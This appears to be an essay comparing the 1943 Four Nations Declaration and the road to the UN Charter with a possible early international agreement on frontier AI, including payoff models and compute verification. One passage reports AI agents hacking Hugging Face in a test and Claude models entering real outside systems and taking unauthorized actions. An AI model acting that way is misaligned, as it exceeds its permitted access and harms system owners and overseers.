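# Agreeing early on an international body for frontier AI: the example of the 1943 Four Nations Declaration

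## Why states might agree on an institution before they need it

Governments sometimes agree that an international institution should exist before they agree on what it may do. The United Nations began that way. On 30 October 1943 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China signed the Four Nations Declaration in Moscow, and in clause 4 they recognised the necessity of a general international organisation "at the earliest practicable date". Its powers and voting rules were settled later, in the United Nations Charter, which entered into force just under two years after the declaration. Some governments and company heads now call for international action on the most capable AI systems, but they do not agree on what an overseeing body would do. The question is whether governments could likewise commit to such a body first and settle its powers later.

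A commitment of that kind is an agreement in principle, in which governments say publicly that an institution should exist before they have worked out its powers, membership and voting rules. The charter is the treaty that creates the institution and settles those details. Years can pass between the two, and governments change their minds. States can guard against this through pre-commitment, which means binding themselves now to a later course of action so that refusing has consequences for them. A government that signs an agreement in principle and then loses interest faces only embarrassment, unless the text or the politics around it add more serious consequences.

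A headline about countries "agreeing on" an AI body could refer to a declaration, a treaty or a working institution. A declaration is a political statement and normally creates no legal duty. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, though it may require little more than another meeting. A working institution has staff, money and members who act on its decisions, and governments can sign both a declaration and a treaty without creating the institution.

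Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which change from year to year. Some proposals therefore tie duties to a capability threshold, a defined level of AI ability that triggers an agreed action, such as a meeting or a pause, when it is crossed. Verification is how states check that others are keeping an agreement. For AI, it mostly concerns compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), describes a plan in which the United States and China would declare their compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train models only in audited clusters. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement to halt dangerous AI development and made verification a key part of it because the parties do not trust each other.

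### The argument from not knowing who will lead

The usual argument for acting early is that states may accept shared rules while they do not know who will lead, but a known leader would refuse them. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, apply this argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The United States and China could promise now that whichever develops it first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might sign, because a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to a state than a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has developed superintelligence first, it has no reason to offer the same terms.

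To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two states have equal chances of leading. Without a shared body, the leader gets 10 and the other gets 0, so each can expect 5 on average. With a shared body, each gets 6. The total rises from 10 to 12 because the example assumes that common oversight avoids some waste and danger. Both states therefore prefer the shared body, since 6 is more than the 5 they could expect without it.

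If one state pulls ahead, its expected payoff without the body rises. That payoff is ten times the state's chance of leading, so it reaches 6 when the chance is 60%, and above 60% the state refuses. The two states' chances of leading add up to 100%, so both accept only while each has between a 40% and a 60% chance.

The leader may also be tempted to leave after signing. When the race is over, it has 6 inside the body and could have 10 outside it, so the penalty for leaving must outweigh a gain of 4. That penalty might be sanctions, lost access to chips, or retaliation, and it has to hurt a state that has just become much stronger than its partners. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), the fullest treatment of such early deals, concedes that reputational damage and sanctions would not restrain a state whose lead let it take almost everything. Its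 suggested remedies include having both powers grow in step, so that neither can break away in one move, and building AI systems that enforce the terms even against their owners. Nobody has tried using AI systems this way, and the essay expresses only guarded hope ("more hopeful than not") that a deal of this size could hold.

The 60% limit depends on the equal split. Suppose one state has a 70% chance of leading. Without a body, it expects 7 and its rival expects 3, so a body that gave them 8 and 4 would leave both better off. In the example, some bargain is always available, even when one state is certain to lead, as long as the terms favour the leader enough. But both states would accept equal terms only if they agreed early, before either one's chance of leading reached 60%.

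States may also be far more cautious than the example assumes, since it treats a gamble with an average payoff of 5 as worth exactly 5. Forethought works through a case in which the winner of the race controls 10,000 units of resources and the loser is left with 1, while a deal gives each side 5,000. If each power cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so that going from 1 to 10 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, an even gamble between 1 and 10,000 is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100. Both powers then accept an even split as long as each has between roughly an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. The gain from a deal still shrinks as the odds move away from even, so waiting has a downside.

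Some formal support comes from outside AI. Finus and Pintassilgo (2012), in *International environmental agreements under uncertainty*, cite earlier work in which a "veil of uncertainty" helped self-enforcing environmental agreements succeed, and later papers that confirmed this. They found the conclusion intriguing, given how much effort goes into reducing uncertainty about emissions, and tested it in a more general setting.

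### Is the leader really unknown?

The United States may already expect to lead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones and warns that states' incentives to sign may depend sensitively on this gap. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Anthropic describes democracies as holding a substantial lead in compute and wants them to keep it. If officials in Washington conclude that they have a better than 60% chance of leading, they would already refuse equal terms in the simple example, but would still accept them on Forethought's assumptions. A lead in months does not convert neatly into a probability of finishing first.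 Nobody can measure that probability, and the argument is weaker because it depends on it.

The even odds that make equal terms acceptable can also make cheating attractive. The worked example hides this drawback because the body delivers its 6 to each state once both have signed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that have no such body to rely on. Each chooses either to race towards superintelligence, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. When the two are nearly level, and fear losing to the rival more than they fear catastrophe, racing is the only stable outcome, because a little corner-cutting could decide the contest. Uncertainty about whether a sprint would succeed at all still helps, because both states then prefer to pause under a wider range of conditions.

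Near-parity also makes verification harder. In Gan's model, two powers pause development while their stocks of chips keep growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a state that secretly resumes work can reach the frozen frontier. A follower that would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause needs only 5.74 months two years in. Voluntary cooperation holds until month 18.9. After that, there is so little time to respond that the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance would cost the parties more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

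These figures describe a scenario with assumed payoffs, so the exact months deserve little weight. But they suggest a reason to start early that is unrelated to who leads. If states begin designing inspections only after a pause has started, they use up part of the time in which the pause can hold. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that new treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and that superintelligence would not necessarily speed this up.

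### Fearon's counterargument

The political scientist Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gave a reason why agreements meant to last may be hard to reach. Earlier theorists had argued that states cheat less when they care about later payoffs and expect to go on dealing with each other, because they have more to lose from retaliation. This effect is called the "shadow of the future". Fearon accepted that it helps states enforce an agreement, but they first have to choose which agreement to enforce. The longer the agreement will last, the more each side gains from securing the terms it prefers, and the more reason it has to hold out for them.

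His model has two possible deals, one better for each state. Both states lose something for as long as they fail to agree, and the one that gives in first gets its worse deal. If they do not settle at once, the expected delay is

T = (x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where x − y is the difference between the two deals, c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without cooperation, and r is the rate at which leaders discount the future. A small r means that they care a great deal about later years. Fearon takes a difference of 1, costs of 5 for each state and a discount rate of 10% a year. The expected delay is then one year, and the states settle within that year about 63% of the time. Put 2% into the same formula and the expected delay becomes five years. The model also has outcomes in which states settle faster, so a long stalemate is a possibility that grows with r's decline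 and never a certainty.

The early Cold War is Fearon's main case. In a June 1955 memo, John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, argued that the Soviet bloc's economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. He thought the Soviets would have to back down first. A government that believes its lead in AI is growing could reason the same way and see an early agreement as a concession.

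An agreement in principle looks like a way round the problem, since a text without voting rules gives states little to hold out over. The hard bargaining has only moved to the charter, though, and by then everyone may know who leads. If governments put firm terms into the early text instead, they keep the advantage of uncertainty but have to fight over those terms straight away. I̶t̶

An early agreement may also be an empty promise. Fearon expected that states which see no way to enforce an agreement would sometimes sign vague ones for political purposes, or framework agreements to structure further talks. Empty promises and useful first steps can look the same at signing, and one way to tell them apart is to see whether work on verification follows. The United States and the Soviet Union failed for years to agree on inspections for a full nuclear test ban, but they agreed to a limited ban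 in 1963 because each could detect the other's tests in the atmosphere. Satellites later made limits on missiles possible by letting each side check the other's compliance.

Fearon's account is also encouraging in some ways. Standing institutions give states a place to bargain and make it politically harder to walk away, as happened in successive rounds of world trade talks. In talks among many states, a government that holds out too long also risks the others signing without it. That risk puts little pressure on a state whose participation is essential to any agreement, as both the United States' and China's are for frontier AI.

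A shorter-term agreement would be easier to negotiate, because each side would have less to gain by holding out. It would also limit the damage if governments turn out to have set rules for a technology they did not yet understand, which Forethought treats as the main objection to early deals. The essay cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, whose signatories provided for a review after 30 years. But each side may race to be the stronger one when the review comes.

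### How early is December 2026?

Governments can still act before capabilities demand it on systems much stronger than today's, and on the question of which country will have them first, but it is late to do so for the systems that companies are already testing. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, recounts that in the summer of 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test run by OpenAI. Anthropic's Claude models also entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had deliberately run those models without their normal cyber safeguards, and that it afterwards moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In September Amodei called on developers to "pace the frontier", that is, to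 slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea, though Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, notes that they did not help with the details. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next model, and said that no incident had prompted this. If governments acted on present systems now, they would be catching up with companies that set their own pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, criticised that arrangement to Fortune (2026), asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

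## The Four Nations Declaration of October 1943

The governments that met in Moscow in October 1943 acted early by comparison. The war in Europe would last about another eighteen months, and none of the governments had a settled plan for the organisation they were about to call necessary. The foreign ministers Cordell Hull (United States), Anthony Eden (Britain) and Vyacheslav Molotov (Soviet Union) led the talks. Foo Ping-sheung, China's ambassador in Moscow, joined them only to sign the declaration.

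### Two earlier declarations

Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill issued the Atlantic Charter on 14 August 1941, after meeting on board ship off Newfoundland. The United States had not yet entered the war. The two leaders said they sought no territorial gains and supported the right of peoples to choose their own form of government. They also looked ahead to a "wider and permanent system of general security", without promising to create one. Sumner Welles, the American under secretary of state, helped draft the text. O'Sullivan, in *Sumner Welles, Postwar Planning and the Quest for a New World Order*, writes that Welles wanted it to pledge American participation in an international organisation. Nobody had told Stalin about the meeting beforehand, and he suspected that the two leaders had aimed their principles at the Soviet Union, which had annexed the Baltic states a year earlier.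 His government endorsed the charter with a reservation about the circumstances of particular countries.

The Declaration by United Nations of 1 January 1942 widened the group. Twenty-six countries signed it and twenty-one more joined later, all endorsing the Atlantic Charter and promising to fight on together. "United Nations" was then the name of the wartime alliance, and it means the same in the 1943 text. Roosevelt put the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China at the head of the list, and most of the other countries followed in alphabetical order. American officials had shown Moscow the draft first and changed some wording because the Soviet Union was not at war with Japan, a difficulty that came up again in 1943.

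Neither text committed anyone to an institution. *Delivering on Ideas* (Ehrhardt, 2022), a history of British planning, notes that the Four Nations Declaration was the first agreement on one between Washington, London and Moscow.

### The American draft

Roosevelt had at first wanted something simpler than an institution. In June 1942 he told Molotov that the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China should act as an international police force after the war. Stalin called the idea "absolutely sound", although the joint force he described left out China. Geoffrey Roberts's *A League of Their Own* treats the exchange as crucial to Soviet thinking about postwar security. Morris's *From 'Peace by Dictation' to International Organisation*, whose title quotes Roosevelt, traces how the American, British and Soviet leaders gradually accepted that smaller states would have to recognise their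 leadership, which required an organisation with wider membership.

Welles led the State Department's planning for an international organisation. He thought that President Wilson had made a fundamental mistake in the First World War by leaving postwar questions until the fighting was over. On 11 August 1943, the day after a meeting at the White House, Welles sent Roosevelt two drafts, which the State Department later printed with his covering letter, *The Acting Secretary of State to the President*. The first was a four-power declaration in eight clauses, and the second was a protocol in thirteen articles that would have set up a provisional organisation during the war. In an accompanying memorandum, Leo Pasvolsky, Hull's special assistant, called the declaration the "first procedural step" and wanted the protocol to follow as quickly as possible.

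The protocol was far more detailed. It provided for a council of eleven, with one member from each of the four powers and seven from regional groups of other states. Decisions needed a two-thirds majority that included all four powers, unless one of them had announced beforehand that it would abstain. One commission would have drawn up limits on armaments, and another would have carried out inspections in the former enemy countries and in any others that accepted limits. The protocol would have taken effect once twenty states, including the four powers, had ratified it.

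In a longer memorandum that month, *The Secretary of State's Special Assistant (Pasvolsky) to the Secretary of State*, Pasvolsky (1943) explained why the United States should begin before the war ended. He expected the ties between the allies to loosen as victory approached. He also wanted to test the Soviet government, which might choose to take little part in world affairs. If it took part from the beginning, it might accept wider commitments, and if it held back, the other allies would know they had to organise more closely without it. Other countries could judge American intentions in the same way. He thought the separate talks on relief, food and currency had left the American public confused about the government's aim.

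The Americans also faced a rival plan from Churchill, who favoured regional councils for Europe, the western hemisphere and the Far East, with a world council above them. In July Eden had proposed an allied commission with wide authority over Europe. Pasvolsky reported that the State Department's committees saw "grave dangers" in basing a world organisation on regional bodies created before it. According to O'Sullivan, Welles had hoped to build the new organisation on regional leagues, so the papers he forwarded went against part of his own design. He resigned later that month, after Hull and another rival had brought allegations about his private conduct to the attention of Congress, and Hull took the declaration forward.

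Hull showed the draft to Eden at Quebec on 20 August. Eden read it and immediately said he liked it, according to the American minutes reproduced in TimeGhost's *Québec Conference 1943 (QUADRANT)*. Roosevelt assured the British that the declaration would not prejudge final decisions about the world order. By 13 September Clement Attlee, the deputy prime minister, had told the Australian government in a cable, published as *Attlee to Curtin* (1943), that the text might go on the agenda in Moscow.

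### What the four governments promised

The United Nations' *The Moscow Declaration on General Security* reproduces all seven clauses of the signed text. In clause 2, those signatories at war with a common enemy promised to act together on its surrender and disarmament. This wording spared the Soviet Union any commitment about Japan. In clause 3, all four promised to take whatever measures they thought necessary if the enemy broke the terms imposed on it.

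The other five clauses concern the postwar order. In clause 1 the four governments promised to continue their wartime "united action" to organise and maintain peace. In clause 4, the agreement in principle, they set four conditions for the future organisation: it should be established as early as practicable, rest on the sovereign equality of peace-loving states, be open to all such states, "large and small", and exist to maintain international peace and security.

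In clause 5, the four powers agreed that until that system existed they would consult one another, and other allies when necessary, "with a view to joint action". In clause 6, they pledged not to use their forces inside other states' territory after the war except for the purposes of the declaration and after joint consultation. In clause 7, they promised to work with one another and the other allies towards a general agreement on regulating armaments.

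Most of the clauses are promises to talk or to go on cooperating. Only clause 6 limited how a signatory could use its own power, and its exceptions were wide. Even in clause 4, no government promised to join the organisation, pay for it or obey it. Clause 5 may have been the most practical, because it gave the four governments something to do together before the charter existed.

### What clause 4 left out

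In clause 4, the signatories did not name any organs of the future organisation or describe how it would vote or enforce its decisions. They named no members, not even themselves, and gave no date. They also did not settle who would decide whether a state was peace-loving.

American officials had already drafted answers to several of these questions, so they knew what they were leaving out and how unsettled their answers were. The protocol of 11 August provided for a council of eleven. A revised outline dated 14 August had the same four great powers and between three and seven other members, with two competing methods of choosing them. Pasvolsky had found three ways to seat the smaller countries and called all of them "intrinsically unsatisfactory". He also expected each large country to want a veto over action touching its vital interests. A council with four permanent members, each able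 to block a decision, would be hard to reconcile with the "sovereign equality" promised in clause 4.

If Hull had insisted on a council in clause 4, the ministers would have had to argue over all this at a twelve-session conference that also covered Italy, Iran, the treatment of Germany and the invasion of France. They might well have gone home without a declaration. Because the text was short, they could agree on it in days and leave the arguments about power for the charter.

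### How the text changed in Moscow

The conference opened on 19 October. At the Soviet delegation's request, measures to shorten the war came first on the agenda, and the American declaration came second. Foo did not take part in the talks, but Hull and Eden briefed him, and he kept a diary that Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, has published. In his entry for Sunday, 24 October, Foo copied out a telegram reporting that the Americans had presented the draft on 21 October and wanted it passed at once. The Soviet side agreed with most of it and asked for time to study amendments.

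The conference approved the text on 26 October, and Hull went through the changes with Foo that evening. Foo listed them in Academia Sinica's *Tuesday, 26 October*.

| Subject | American draft tabled in Moscow | Signed text | Reason in Foo's diary |
|---|---|---|---|
| United action (clause 1) | Action pledged for the war | Adds "against their respective enemies" | None |
| Surrender (clause 2) | Joint action on occupied territory as well | Occupation removed | Armies might have to occupy territory during the fighting, when joint action was impracticable |
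| Enforcement on the enemy (clause 3) | "Requirements" | "Terms" | Wider scope |
| Membership (clause 4) | "All nations" | "All peace-loving States" | To exclude Germany, Japan and similar aggressors |
| Interim period (clause 5) | "Consult and act jointly" | Consult, with other allies where needed, "with a view to joint action" | Small states might fear that the four would decide everything |
| Military advice (draft clause 6) | A technical commission on the forces available in an emergency | Removed | The four could create one anyway, and naming it would open a discussion of its composition |
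| Troops abroad (clause 6) | After joint consultation "and agreement" | After joint consultation | None |
| Armaments (clause 7) | Lightening the burden of armaments | Work with other allies towards a general agreement on regulation | As for clause 5 |

Foo thought the revisions unimportant, but some of them now seem more significant. The draft of clause 5 would have obliged the four powers to act jointly, whereas the signed text obliged them only to consult with that aim. The stated reason was the feelings of small states, but the new wording also released the great powers from a duty. Removing the technical commission eliminated the only body the declaration would have created. The ministers dropped it for much the same reason that they kept clause 4 short, which was that naming a body would have required them to discuss who sat on it.

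The two words removed from clause 6 mattered most for eastern Europe. Had "agreement" stayed in the text, each power would have needed its partners' consent before using troops in another country after the war. The final text required only consultation, so a power could go ahead despite its partners' objections. Foo did not record who asked for the deletion. The Soviet Union had an obvious interest in it, though Britain and the United States gained the same freedom. In a circular of 5 November, Molotov told Soviet diplomats that his delegation had claimed a right to make postwar security agreements with neighbouring allies without depending on consultation with others (USSR People's Commissariat on Foreign Affairs, 1943).

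Negotiation weakened some clauses but strengthened the one on armaments. Welles's August draft contained a promise to seek a general agreement on armaments, but the version tabled in Moscow, as Foo copied it, referred only to lightening the burden of armaments. The ministers restored the more definite promise and included the other allies in it.

### China's signature

Whether China should sign was one of the hardest questions at the conference. Hull told Foo that the Soviets objected because three governments had called the meeting and a fourth signature would not fit its purpose. The Soviet Union was also not at war with Japan, and Foo believed that it had kept its distance from China for fear of provoking the Japanese. Morris adds that Soviet leaders worried about a future alliance between China and the United States, and that the British disliked Chinese hostility to empire. The Soviet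 and British governments both doubted that China was a great power. American officials admitted that it was not yet one, but expected it to become one and to side with them.

Eden supported Hull on the point. On 24 October the British ambassador, Archibald Clark Kerr, suggested sparing Molotov embarrassment by having the three governments issue the declaration and invite China to join it. Hull refused, according to *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Harriman)*. Under this plan China would have joined the same text by invitation, but Hull wanted it to be one of the governments issuing the declaration.

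Two days later Hull won the argument, on condition that Foo's government gave him full powers to sign. If they did not arrive by Friday 29 October, the other three would sign without China. Hull told Foo to cable Chongqing, the wartime capital, through Washington in case the direct route failed. Foo sent telegrams to Chiang Kai-shek, China's leader, and to the foreign minister, T. V. Soong. The next evening Stettinius (1943), *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in China (Gauss)*, instructed the US ambassador in Chongqing to press Chiang on the "vital importance" of sending the powers at once.

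On Thursday morning Foo still had no authority to sign. He decided to tell the three ministers that it had come, although he knew this would be illegal, and drafted a report to Chiang asking to be disciplined for it. The real authority arrived while his staff were preparing the cable, as he recounts in *Thursday, 28 October*. Hull then had its wording revised so that Molotov could not object that China was claiming a place at the conference. The new version authorized Foo only to sign a declaration "concluded at the Moscow Conference".

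On Saturday 30 October Foo waited for two hours in the American delegation's room before an aide called him in. The four men signed one copy in Russian and three in English, as he describes in *Saturday, 30 October*. British and American reporters in Moscow were still expecting a three-power declaration. Hull afterwards told the press that there had been no opposition to China "as such", and he and Foo agreed not to mention the difficulty publicly. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State*, Hull's own note of his conversation with Foo, confirms that there had been a difficulty. Foo knew of the dispute mainly through Hull, who had reason to play up his own efforts, but Harriman's record of Clark Kerr's proposal supports the main point.

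Signing brought China prestige more than any specific benefit. Foo wrote that China had become the equal of the other three signatories, and Chiang congratulated him on strengthening its diplomatic status. Morris, however, writes that China entered the group because one great power insisted and the other two gave way, and that even the Americans did not treat it as a true peer in the planning that followed.

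### The commission and the spheres of responsibility

As a next step, the Soviet delegation proposed a commission to begin working out the organisation promised in clause 4. Its draft resolution, which the State Department printed as *Proposal of the Soviet Delegation Concerning the Creation of a Commission*, included Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, but not China. Molotov could therefore accept China as a signatory to the principle and still try to keep the design of the organisation among the other three powers.

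Roberts traces the idea to Maxim Litvinov, a former foreign commissar who headed the Soviet commission on the postwar order, and argues that it led to the talks at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington the following summer. Fearon warns that governments sometimes sign vague agreements for show, but a government that wanted only a gesture had little reason to ask for a working body a few days later. The Soviet government may, however, have wanted one to control the result.

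Eden also proposed a declaration on joint responsibility for Europe. The British delegation had brought a draft, the opening of which is in the State Department's *Memorandum by the British Delegation to the Moscow Conference* (1943). In point 1 the three governments would have affirmed that every people was free to choose its own government. Point 4 favoured general responsibility for Europe over separate spheres. Eden first wanted both points in the Four Nations Declaration, then withdrew them to make that declaration easier for the ministers to adopt. At the final session he asked whether they might at least publish the two points.

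According to the State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of the Final Meeting of the Moscow Conference* (1943), Litvinov objected that the Atlantic Charter already covered the principles, and that denying spheres of influence would make people suspect that somebody had wanted them. He also asked why the text applied only to Europe. Eden replied that Europe's small nations were more suspicious, but he did not press the matter. Hull was sympathetic but doubted that there was time, and the ministers postponed the matter to a later conference.

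Three weeks earlier Litvinov had written a paper recommending that the great powers divide the world into "zones of security". Roberts, who describes the paper, stresses that the Soviet leadership did not adopt Litvinov's scheme, so it does not prove that Moscow had a plan to conceal. Still, the ministers published a declaration about sovereign equality that contained no promise against spheres of influence, and they reached no decision on Poland, where the question was most pressing. Morris quotes Hull dismissing the Polish dispute as a "piddling little thing" that must not obstruct cooperation between the great powers. The ministers reached an early agreement partly by leaving these questions open, and Poland was not represented at the talks.

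### What each government wanted

Each of the four signatories worried that a partner would withdraw once the war was over, and hoped that a public promise would make withdrawal harder. In that sense, the declaration was an attempt at pre-commitment. The usual argument for an early agreement on AI is that the parties are unsure who will lead, but this was not why the four signed, since they expected to be the leading powers.

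Hull worried about his own country as well as the Soviet Union. In 1919 the Senate had rejected the Treaty of Versailles and with it American membership of the League of Nations, the international body founded after the First World War. In a memorandum from the Moscow conference, Hull called it "disastrous" to postpone everything until the military outcome was clear, and said that any American official who announced such a policy would lose power overnight. He was surely exaggerating, since he still thought it necessary to campaign against isolationism. At home he had spent more than a year conferring with leaders of all parties, and Congress was passing its own resolutions in favour of an international body. In November he told reporters that the four-power agreement came from a wish to "push away isolationism", as the Ashburton Guardian's *Moscow Declaration* (1943) reported. He added that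 the country could choose cooperation of the kind outlined in Moscow "or no programme at all".

Britain wanted the United States committed to keeping the peace in Europe. Ehrhardt writes that Foreign Office officials remembered 1919 as a nightmare and were ready to accept the broad American design to prevent a repetition. The Cabinet had not approved the officials' own plans, partly because Churchill did not want to commit the country to ambitious aims before the fighting was over. A declaration without details suited this situation because Eden could support it in Moscow without first persuading the Cabinet to approve a plan.

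Soviet motives are harder to establish. Hull told Foo that Stalin hoped the United States would give up isolationism, according to Foo's diary for *Monday, 1 November*. Hull was eager to hear this, so his report needs some caution, but it fits the Soviet interest in keeping Germany and Japan weak after the war. Morris lists further aims: equal prestige with the other two powers, time to recover, and friendly governments along the western border. The most urgent aim in October 1943 was an Allied landing in France. Molotov's circular to Soviet diplomats lists the invasion first among the subjects discussed. Litvinov, briefing allied envoys on 10 November, also called shortening the war the most important item, though he described the declaration as an important document for keeping the peace, according to Foo's diary for *Wednesday, 10 November*.

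Historians disagree about how much the United Nations mattered to Soviet leaders. Mark Mazower, whom Roberts quotes, portrays it as mainly an Anglo-American creation and detects a Soviet "lack of interest" in it. Roberts argues from Soviet planning papers that a successor to the League was a central concern, and that the United Nations was at least as much a Soviet creation as a British or American one. The conference records fit Roberts's view better on one point, since the Soviet government proposed the preparatory commission and is unlikely to have done so if it had no interest in the organisation. The records also show that Soviet leaders cared most about unity among the great powers, and accepted the wider membership that Britain and the United States wanted.

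Ehrhardt criticizes the older histories for a different reason, that they give the Roosevelt administration too much credit and overlook the Foreign Office. The Americans do have a strong claim to credit for the declaration itself. The State Department wrote the draft, Hull carried it to Moscow, and most of its wording survived. But the other governments were not equally willing to keep publicizing it. In 1944, as American opinion turned against what looked like unilateral Soviet acts, Hull urged Molotov to restate his support. Molotov replied through his ambassador that he saw no reason to do so, as Hull noted in another *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State*.

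## From the declaration to the United Nations Charter, 1943 to 1945

Hull could sign a declaration in Moscow, but only the Senate could take the United States into an organisation, and it had refused after the First World War. The House of Representatives took up the question before the ministers met, voting 360 to 29 on 21 September 1943 for a resolution by J. William Fulbright, a new congressman from Arkansas, as Wairarapa Times-Age's *Great Majority* (1943) reported. The resolution, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *House Resolution Calling For An International Peace Organization* (1943), favoured "appropriate international machinery" with enough power to keep a just and lasting peace, and American participation in it. One opponent complained that the House was taking over a duty the Constitution gives to the Senate alone, according to Fascinating Politics' *The Fulbright and Connally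 Resolutions* (2026).

The senators seem to have agreed with this complaint. Eight days later a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee shelved Fulbright's text and decided to write its own. Some senators wanted to wait for the result of the Moscow conference, according to Papers Past's *Senate Sidesteps Committing U.S.A. In Post-War Affairs*. Tom Connally of Texas, the committee's chairman, opened the debate on its draft on 25 October, while Hull was still in Moscow. The draft proposed that the United States join other free nations in establishing an "international authority with power to prevent aggression". Several senators wanted "organization" instead. Connally (1943) explained in *Declaratory of War and Peace Aims of the United States* that the committee had chosen "authority" because it could cover existing bodies, such as the World Court or even the League of Nations,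 as well as new ones.

Because of the declaration, Connally proposed on 3 November adding its clause 4 to the resolution almost word for word. A second new paragraph stated that any resulting treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The Senate passed the amended resolution on 5 November by 85 votes to 5. Connally had said that the present Senate could not bind a future one and that senators were "not agreeing in advance to ratify any treaty". But 85 senators had now publicly supported an organisation whose council, voting rules and military powers did not yet exist, and they would find it awkward to object later to the idea itself.

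### Dumbarton Oaks

After the declaration, each of the four governments appointed a committee of experts to draft a charter, according to the United Nations' *Preparatory Years*. The United States had set up its first planning committee in December 1939, but Soviet officials drew up their first substantive plan only in December 1943. Ehrhardt's *Dumbarton Oaks* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2024) describes the four governments' plans as they stood by summer 1944. All four had an assembly, a small council, a court and a secretariat. The Soviet plan was the shortest and left economic and social questions to other bodies. The Chinese plan put far more weight on international law and was the only one to call explicitly for the equality of states and races. American and British officials thought it too idealistic.

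The governments exchanged their plans in late July 1944 and sent delegations to Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington, the following month. The American, British and Soviet delegations met from 21 August to 28 September, and the Chinese delegation then took the Soviet one's place until 7 October. The usual explanation is again that the Soviet Union was not at war with Japan. Ehrhardt's explanation is that the Soviet government refused to negotiate on equal terms with Chiang's government, which it regarded as an American "pet project". The two reasons are compatible, and both put China at a disadvantage, because its delegates joined the talks after the other three had agreed on the text and added nothing of substance to it.

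The *Dumbarton Oaks Proposals* (1944), as published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), supplied most of the details that clause 4 had left out. Every member would have one vote in a General Assembly. A Security Council of eleven would have permanent seats for the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, China and "in due course" France, and the assembly would elect the other six members for two-year terms. All members would promise to carry out the council's decisions. They would also make armed forces available to it, under agreements that each state would still have to ratify. A committee of the permanent members' chiefs of staff would direct these forces.

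The three delegations came close to full agreement. On 21 September, *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius) to President Roosevelt* (Stettinius, 1944) listed five points still in dispute. The published text settled at least two of them by including an exception for states' domestic affairs and a reference to human rights. The American diplomat Charles Bohlen, quoted in Dumbarton Oaks Archives' *The Dumbarton Oaks Conversations, 1944* (2017), later said that the talks had left two issues unresolved: voting in the Security Council and a Soviet demand that all sixteen Soviet republics have seats in the General Assembly.

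All three governments accepted that a permanent member should have a veto, but they disagreed about whether it should keep the veto when it was a party to the dispute. The British opposed this from the start, while the Soviet delegation insisted on it. The Americans first leaned towards the Soviet position and then moved to the British one. At one point the disagreement threatened to end the talks. The delegates published the proposals anyway, with a note under the heading "Voting" that the question was "still under consideration".

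### The Yalta formula

Roosevelt sent Stalin and Churchill a compromise on 5 December 1944, and Stettinius, by then secretary of state, explained it at the Yalta conference on 6 February 1945. The American memorandum, reproduced in TimeGhost's *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)*, has three rules:

1. Each member of the council has one vote.
2. Decisions on procedural matters need seven votes in favour, from any members.
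3. Decisions on all other matters need seven votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". In decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes, a member that is a party to the dispute must abstain.

The third rule is a compromise between the British and Soviet positions. A great power cannot vote when the council is urging it to settle a dispute, but it can vote when the council is considering forcing it to do anything. The memorandum listed which decisions fell into each category.

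| Decision | Votes needed, out of eleven | Could one permanent member block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure, such as the order of the agenda | Any seven | No |
| Peaceful settlement, such as a call to negotiate | Seven, including every permanent member outside the dispute | Yes, unless it is a party |
| Whether a threat to peace exists, and what to do about it | Seven, including all five permanent members | Yes, even over its own conduct |
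| Recommending new members, expulsions or a secretary-general | Seven, including all five permanent members | Yes |

Suppose a permanent member sends troops into a neighbouring country. Any seven members can put the matter on the agenda. If the council then votes on recommending that the two countries negotiate, the invader has to abstain, and the motion passes with seven of the remaining ten votes, as long as they include those of the other four permanent members. If the invader ignores the recommendation and the council votes on cutting off its trade, the invader may vote, and its vote against defeats the motion even if the other ten members support it. The five permanent members cannot act alone either, since they need two of the elected members to reach seven.

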